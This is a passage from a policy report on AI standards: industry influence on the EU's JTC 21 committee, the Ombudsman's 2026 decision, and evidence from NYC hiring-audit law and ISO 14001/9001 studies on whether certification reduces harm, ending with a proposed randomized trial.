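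The 143 are also only part of the committee. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the corporate and consultancy share could be between 39% (78 of 200) and 68% (135 of 200), depending on who the missing 57 were. Self-reporting seems to favour consultants over civil servants, because a consultant can win clients by advertising committee work on LinkedIn, while a civil servant gains little from it. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, sees no reason to assume that self-reporting favours any group.

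The European Commission has given differing accounts of who sits on the committee. In its January 2025 response, it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, but it did not say how many people answered. The membership may have changed, or self-employed consultants may have counted as independents. The Commission also admits that it holds no official statistics, and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

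### Influence beyond the head count

National bodies hold the votes in JTC 21, so a majority of experts does not automatically win. But a large company can join the national committee in every country where it has an office. An unnamed expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands to express very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although delegation heads must present the position that their national committee has agreed.

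Standards committees have far fewer active participants than members. An officer in one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. A company or consumer group that can pay someone to be one of those five has influence far out of proportion to its share of the membership.

Companies are probably over-represented on JTC 21, especially among the people who write the drafts, but other groups also take part. EU law recognises four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standards work. They have no vote, but the Commission pays each of them between €366,000 and €1.65 million a year for their work on standards of all kinds. Small Business Standards leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the European consumer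 organisation ANEC has experts in every working group.

### The complaint and the Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025, in case 1974/2025/MIK. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests.

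In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission argued that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules and that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it. In its view, the court judgment that gave the public access to finished standards therefore does not apply to drafts and minutes. It also said that it supervises the process, with seven officials following JTC 21's work and about a dozen having reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. Anyone can comment during a public enquiry, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after it is cited.

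The Commission refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said this would exclude AI providers and their technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to ban people with an interest, but a Microsoft engineer can disclose her employer and still take part. Disclosure is evidently workable, since Corporate Europe Observatory could analyse the national AI committees in France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands using public information about their members. There is a better case for keeping minutes private, because delegates may compromise less readily if their employers can read every concession.

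In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the Court of Justice had not decided whether there is also an overriding public interest in disclosing minutes and participant lists. So the Commission's legal argument may be right, but no court has confirmed it.

Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration, and the European Ombudsman announced the result two days later. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to use its available means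 to make the bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions.

The decision clears the Commission of administering the system badly. It does not settle whether the EU should let private committees make these choices, and the Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding. The Commission had already proposed its own reforms in October to speed up standardisation and increase the representation of smaller companies, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Adding small companies would make the committees less dependent on large ones but would do little for the rejected job applicant.

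### Do legislators already make the choices?

Defenders of the system can answer that elected legislators make the value choices when they write a law's essential requirements, and that committees only work out the details. This is partly true of the AI Act. Legislators decided which uses to ban and which to treat as high-risk, and they made the Act about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO and IEC's definition of risk would have let companies balance profit against human rights. Nobody had challenged that definition in SC 42, but its opponents in JTC 21 could point to the Act's focus on fundamental rights.

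But the Act also requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" and accuracy to be "appropriate", without setting a limit for either. JTC 21 must therefore decide how many errors are too many, which groups of people to compare, and how large a difference between them to tolerate, or leave these decisions to each provider. The Commission's review cannot fully solve this problem because it checks standards against the law, which provides little to check the committee's limits against where legislators set none. The Commission also says it has no power to interfere in the technical content of standards that meet the law's objectives.

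### What expertise can settle

Another defence is that the work needs experts, many of whom work for companies. Suppose a developer can make its hiring program strict or lenient, with the following invented results for the same applicants.

| Setting | Qualified applicants rejected | Unqualified applicants interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 | 100 |
| Lenient | 10 | 300 |

The lenient setting spares 20 qualified applicants a wrongful rejection but adds 200 wasted interviews, or ten for each applicant spared. If an interview costs the employer €100, it pays €1,000 per applicant spared.

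An engineer should produce this table, because without her the committee might set a limit that no program can meet. But she is no better able than a trade unionist to judge whether €1,000 is too much to pay to spare someone a wrongful rejection. If most committee members work for companies that would have to pay for the interviews, the committee will probably favour the strict setting, even if everyone argues honestly.

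*Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* accepts that delegating decisions to experts is not inherently a problem, and cites central banking as a precedent. It objects to corporate dominance, limited transparency and the high cost of taking part. The comparison with central banks supports this objection, because the public knows who sets interest rates and parliaments can question them, while JTC 21 publishes neither its members' affiliations nor its minutes. The need for expertise justifies giving engineers a large role, but the committee still has to decide how to weigh one person's loss against another's.

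### Disclosing a choice without making it

A committee can also let the provider choose the setting and require it to disclose that choice. The hiring company would have to state which setting it uses, how many mistakes of each kind to expect, and why it considers them justified. Committees can agree on a disclosure requirement more easily than on a limit, because nobody has to give up their idea of fairness.

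Disclosure still leaves the committee with some value choices. It must decide what the company reports, to whom, and for which groups. A report that only employers receive does not help applicants. If the standard requires separate figures for men and women but not for disabled people, a serious problem for disabled applicants can remain hidden.

A disclosure clause of this kind might also fail the Commission's review, because the checklist for harmonised standards calls for clear wording that leaves "no room for arbitrary choices" and for tests that others can reproduce. If the Commission cited the standard anyway, a company could choose a bad trade-off, disclose it properly and still benefit from the presumption of conformity. Disclosure therefore works better in voluntary standards, where customers and regulators can still reject the trade-off.

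For harmonised standards, the EU would do better to set the few most important limits itself and let JTC 21 specify how to measure them. Where the AI Act allows it, the Commission could set those limits through common specifications, and would then have to defend the €1,000 in public. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February that it was not planning any common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

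## Does following AI standards make systems safer?

A standard for AI hiring tools helps applicants only if companies follow it and following it reduces mistakes. Evidence on adoption shows how many companies say they use a standard, evidence on conformity shows whether they do what it requires, and evidence on outcomes shows whether fewer people are harmed. Adoption surveys are the easiest to find, partly because firms that sell AI audits and software like to publish them.

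### Who says they follow a standard

In *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, reports on a poll of more than 3,400 people in these and related jobs. Ninety per cent believed that employees at their organisation were using AI. ISACA reported separately that only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system and tested it regularly, and that 56% did not know how long it would take to halt a system after a security incident. Some of the 56% may have jobs that don't involve this. Still, the AI RMF calls for a way to switch off a system that isn't working as intended, and many of these organisations would struggle to show that theirs works.

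Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey 2026* (2026), run with the vendor konaAI, found a similar gap among 193 compliance, ethics, risk and audit leaders. More than 83% used AI tools, but only about 25% had a strong governance framework. Schellman (2026), the firm that certified AWS, surveyed 525 professionals in the United States and found that 74% considered their organisation ready for an AI audit, while Schellman judged that 27% were. Schellman sells audits, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared, but ISACA's figures also suggest that organisations are more confident than their practices justify.

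These surveys mostly concern AI governance in general. Figures for a particular framework are harder to interpret. Optro's *Benchmarking AI governance*, for example, reports that 49% of surveyed organisations are "aligning" with the AI RMF. Since users may choose which parts to follow, "aligning" could involve very little.

GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 (quality), 676,232 for ISO 14001 (environmental management) and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001 (information security). The 16 standards it covers do not include ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management), which was then about a year old. Even an accurate count of certificates would be weak evidence of safety, since a certificate does not cover how a model behaves.

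### What New York employers did when the law required audits

Since July 2023, employers that screen job candidates with a tool covered by New York City's Local Law 144 have had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, although US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

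In Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found published audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including human judgement. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Since outsiders cannot see how an employer weighs the output, they cannot tell whether it is breaking the law or has no covered tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced discrimination.

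Across the 13 distinct reports in that study, 96% of 386 impact ratios exceeded 0.8. These good results may not be representative, because an employer with a bad result has an obvious reason to keep it private or to decide that the law does not cover its tool.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Many audits had missing demographic data, questionable uses of test data, or measures that did not match how employers use the tools.

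Missing data can change the answer. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, and so do 4 of 40 applicants who did not state their sex. Leaving out those 40 gives a ratio of 0.84. If all of them were women, it would be much lower:

(42 + 4)/(100 + 40) ≈ 0.33, and 0.33/0.50 ≈ 0.66

An honest auditor could therefore publish a figure above 0.8 for a tool that falls well below it.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. That department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the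 Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The city agreed to most of the changes the auditors recommended. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

New York's experience applies fairly well to the AI RMF, which gives its users at least as much discretion. It applies less well to ISO/IEC 42001, because certifiers check the scope and outsiders can confirm that a certificate exists. A certifier could also risk its accreditation if it found one problem where another auditor found 17. However, both in New York and under ISO/IEC 42001, the company being assessed chooses and pays the auditor.

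### ISO 14001 and pollution

Evidence on outcomes takes time to accumulate, and ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old. Companies also do not yet count AI incidents in the same way, so differences between their records would partly reflect differences in how they count. Researchers have, however, used pollution data to study a much older management standard, ISO 14001.

Like ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 14001 is a management system standard, so it sets no limit on emissions. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 major sources of air pollution in the United States and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after controlling for other explanations. Their companion paper on about 3,700 facilities, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found that joining ISO 14001 also improved compliance with government regulations.

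Later studies had mixed results. Arocena, Orcos and Zouaghi followed 583 listed companies in 46 countries from 2009 to 2018 and linked ISO 14001 to lower carbon emissions relative to a company's size. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance*, studied toxic releases by US makers of transport equipment. They found that the standard was associated with less on-site pollution at large firms, but not with less pollution at small firms or less off-site pollution. An earlier version of their paper, *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, cites four studies that found no relationship between the standard and environmental performance.

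ISO 14001 therefore seems to help some firms, but not dependably. That is still evidence against the view that a process standard without a pass mark has no effect. The comparison with AI has a serious weakness, though. ISO 14001 may have helped the facilities in the 2005 study because their managers could measure emissions in tonnes and answered to a regulator under the Clean Air Act. A company that wants to reduce its chatbot's harmful answers often has no comparable measure or regulator.

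### Certificates without changed practice

Customers usually see the certificate but not the daily work behind it. A firm that wants a certificate mainly for its reputation can therefore prepare the documents, pass the audit and change little else, which researchers call decoupling.

*Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found no significant overall difference in environmental performance between facilities certified to ISO 14001 and uncertified facilities. Certified facilities performed better than uncertified ones only if they had implemented the standard well.

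The result for the whole sample matters most to a buyer who knows only that a supplier has a certificate. Facilities that implemented the standard carefully performed better, which is encouraging but harder to interpret, because they might have taken pollution seriously without it.

Decoupling could be easier with AI than with pollution. An inspector can find a leaking tank by walking around a factory, but a nurse who approves a chatbot's drafts without reading them leaves the same record of approvals as one who reads every word. To detect the problem, auditors would have to plant a faulty draft or compare the time staff spend on each message with its length.

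### ISO 9001 and the people who work under it

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with companies that did not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment, payroll and average earnings.

The results for safety were much weaker. Injury rates fell slightly among adopters, but total injury costs did not. This isn't a failure of ISO 9001, which is about consistent quality, but it shows that a management standard can accompany business success while doing little for the people who could get hurt. Evidence that ISO/IEC 42001 wins customers or that certified AI companies grow faster would therefore not show that the people their systems misjudge are better off. ISO/IEC 42001 has a better chance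 of helping them than ISO 9001 because it requires an assessment of effects on other people.

### Why certified companies might look safer anyway

Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, and they would probably have fewer accidents even without it. This is selection bias. In an invented example where certification has no effect, 50 of 100 companies are well run and have two AI incidents a year each, while the other 50 are badly run and have six each.

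| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run companies | 40 | 10 |
| Badly run companies | 10 | 40 |
| Incidents in total | 40 × 2 + 10 × 6 = 140 | 10 × 2 + 40 × 6 = 260 |
| Incidents per company | 2.8 | 5.2 |

The certified companies have 46% fewer incidents, and a certifier could truthfully advertise that figure. Comparing well-run certified companies only with well-run uncertified ones would show that the certificate did nothing. Researchers use matching, as in Levine and Toffel's study, to approximate this kind of comparison. But they can match companies only on what they can observe, such as sales and payroll, so they can't account for a manager's willingness to listen to bad news, which isn't in the records.

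The bias can also make a standard look less effective than it is. Nemati and colleagues suggest that heavily polluting facilities may seek ISO 14001 certification to reduce public pressure and inspections. An AI developer might do the same after a scandal. Certified companies may also report more incidents because the standard makes them look for problems. If a hospital starts checking its chatbot's replies and finds 300 previously unnoticed errors a year, its incident count rises from zero to 300 even though its patients are safer.

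One way to avoid selection bias is to study companies that had no choice. In the 1990s, 14 US states began requiring factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce the risk, without telling them what to change. *Are management-based regulations effective?* used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those in the 14 states with those elsewhere, and found a measurable improvement in environmental performance. This is probably the best evidence here that compulsory planning can reduce harm, since even badly run plants in those states had to plan. However, the states may have differed in other ways, and the plants reported their own releases. Because the law required planning, the result supports the EU's approach more than a voluntary framework.

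### A study that could answer the question

A lottery would deal with selection bias more thoroughly. Suppose a health ministry recruits clinics that use chatbots to answer patients and have no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It chooses half of them at random and pays for their certification now, then makes the rest the same offer in two years. Because the assignment is random, well-run clinics should be about equally common in both groups.

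Researchers should run their own tests rather than rely on the clinics' incident reports. They would send every chatbot the same 1,000 invented patient messages before the lottery and a different, equally hard set two years later. The clinics would agree to this in advance without knowing the messages or the dates. Doctors who did not know which clinics had certificates would grade the clinics' replies, so the grades would reflect staff checks as well as the model.

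How many clinics would this take? Assume that a typical clinic sends 12 replies with serious errors, that the standard deviation between clinics is 9, and that certification prevents 3 of the 12. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 9²/3² ≈ 141 clinics in each group

Some clinics would not finish, and some in the waiting group would pay for their own certificate. If 70% of the first group and 10% of the waiting group became certified, the expected difference between the groups would shrink to 60% of 3, or 1.8 errors:

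2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 9²/1.8² ≈ 392 clinics in each group

The researchers would have to compare all the clinics that won the lottery with all those that did not, because comparing only the clinics that ended up certified with the rest would bring back selection bias. Certifying about 274 clinics at $7,500 each, the price assumed earlier for a small firm's audit, would cost about $2 million, and the tests would be extra. That seems cheap for a standard that governments and customers may rely on for decades.

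If certification didn't reduce errors, unannounced visits to some of the certified clinics would help explain why. The standard would need better requirements if staff were following the procedures, but the problem would lie with the audits if staff were ignoring them.

This design would not work for the developers of the most capable models, because there are too few of them to divide into groups and catastrophes are too rare to compare between groups. Results from clinics would also be of little use in judging the main dangers of these models, such as helping with a cyberattack. Researchers would learn more about these companies from repeated outside tests of each new model than from comparing certificates.

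Comparing the effects of different laws could provide further evidence, as it did for toxic chemicals. Colorado's 2024 act might have allowed such a comparison if the legislature had not replaced it. The EU's rules for hiring software are due to apply in December 2027. Researchers could test the same vendors' products in Europe and elsewhere before and after that date, tracking older versions that are exempt. They would need to start in the first half of 2027, before vendors begin changing their products to comply.
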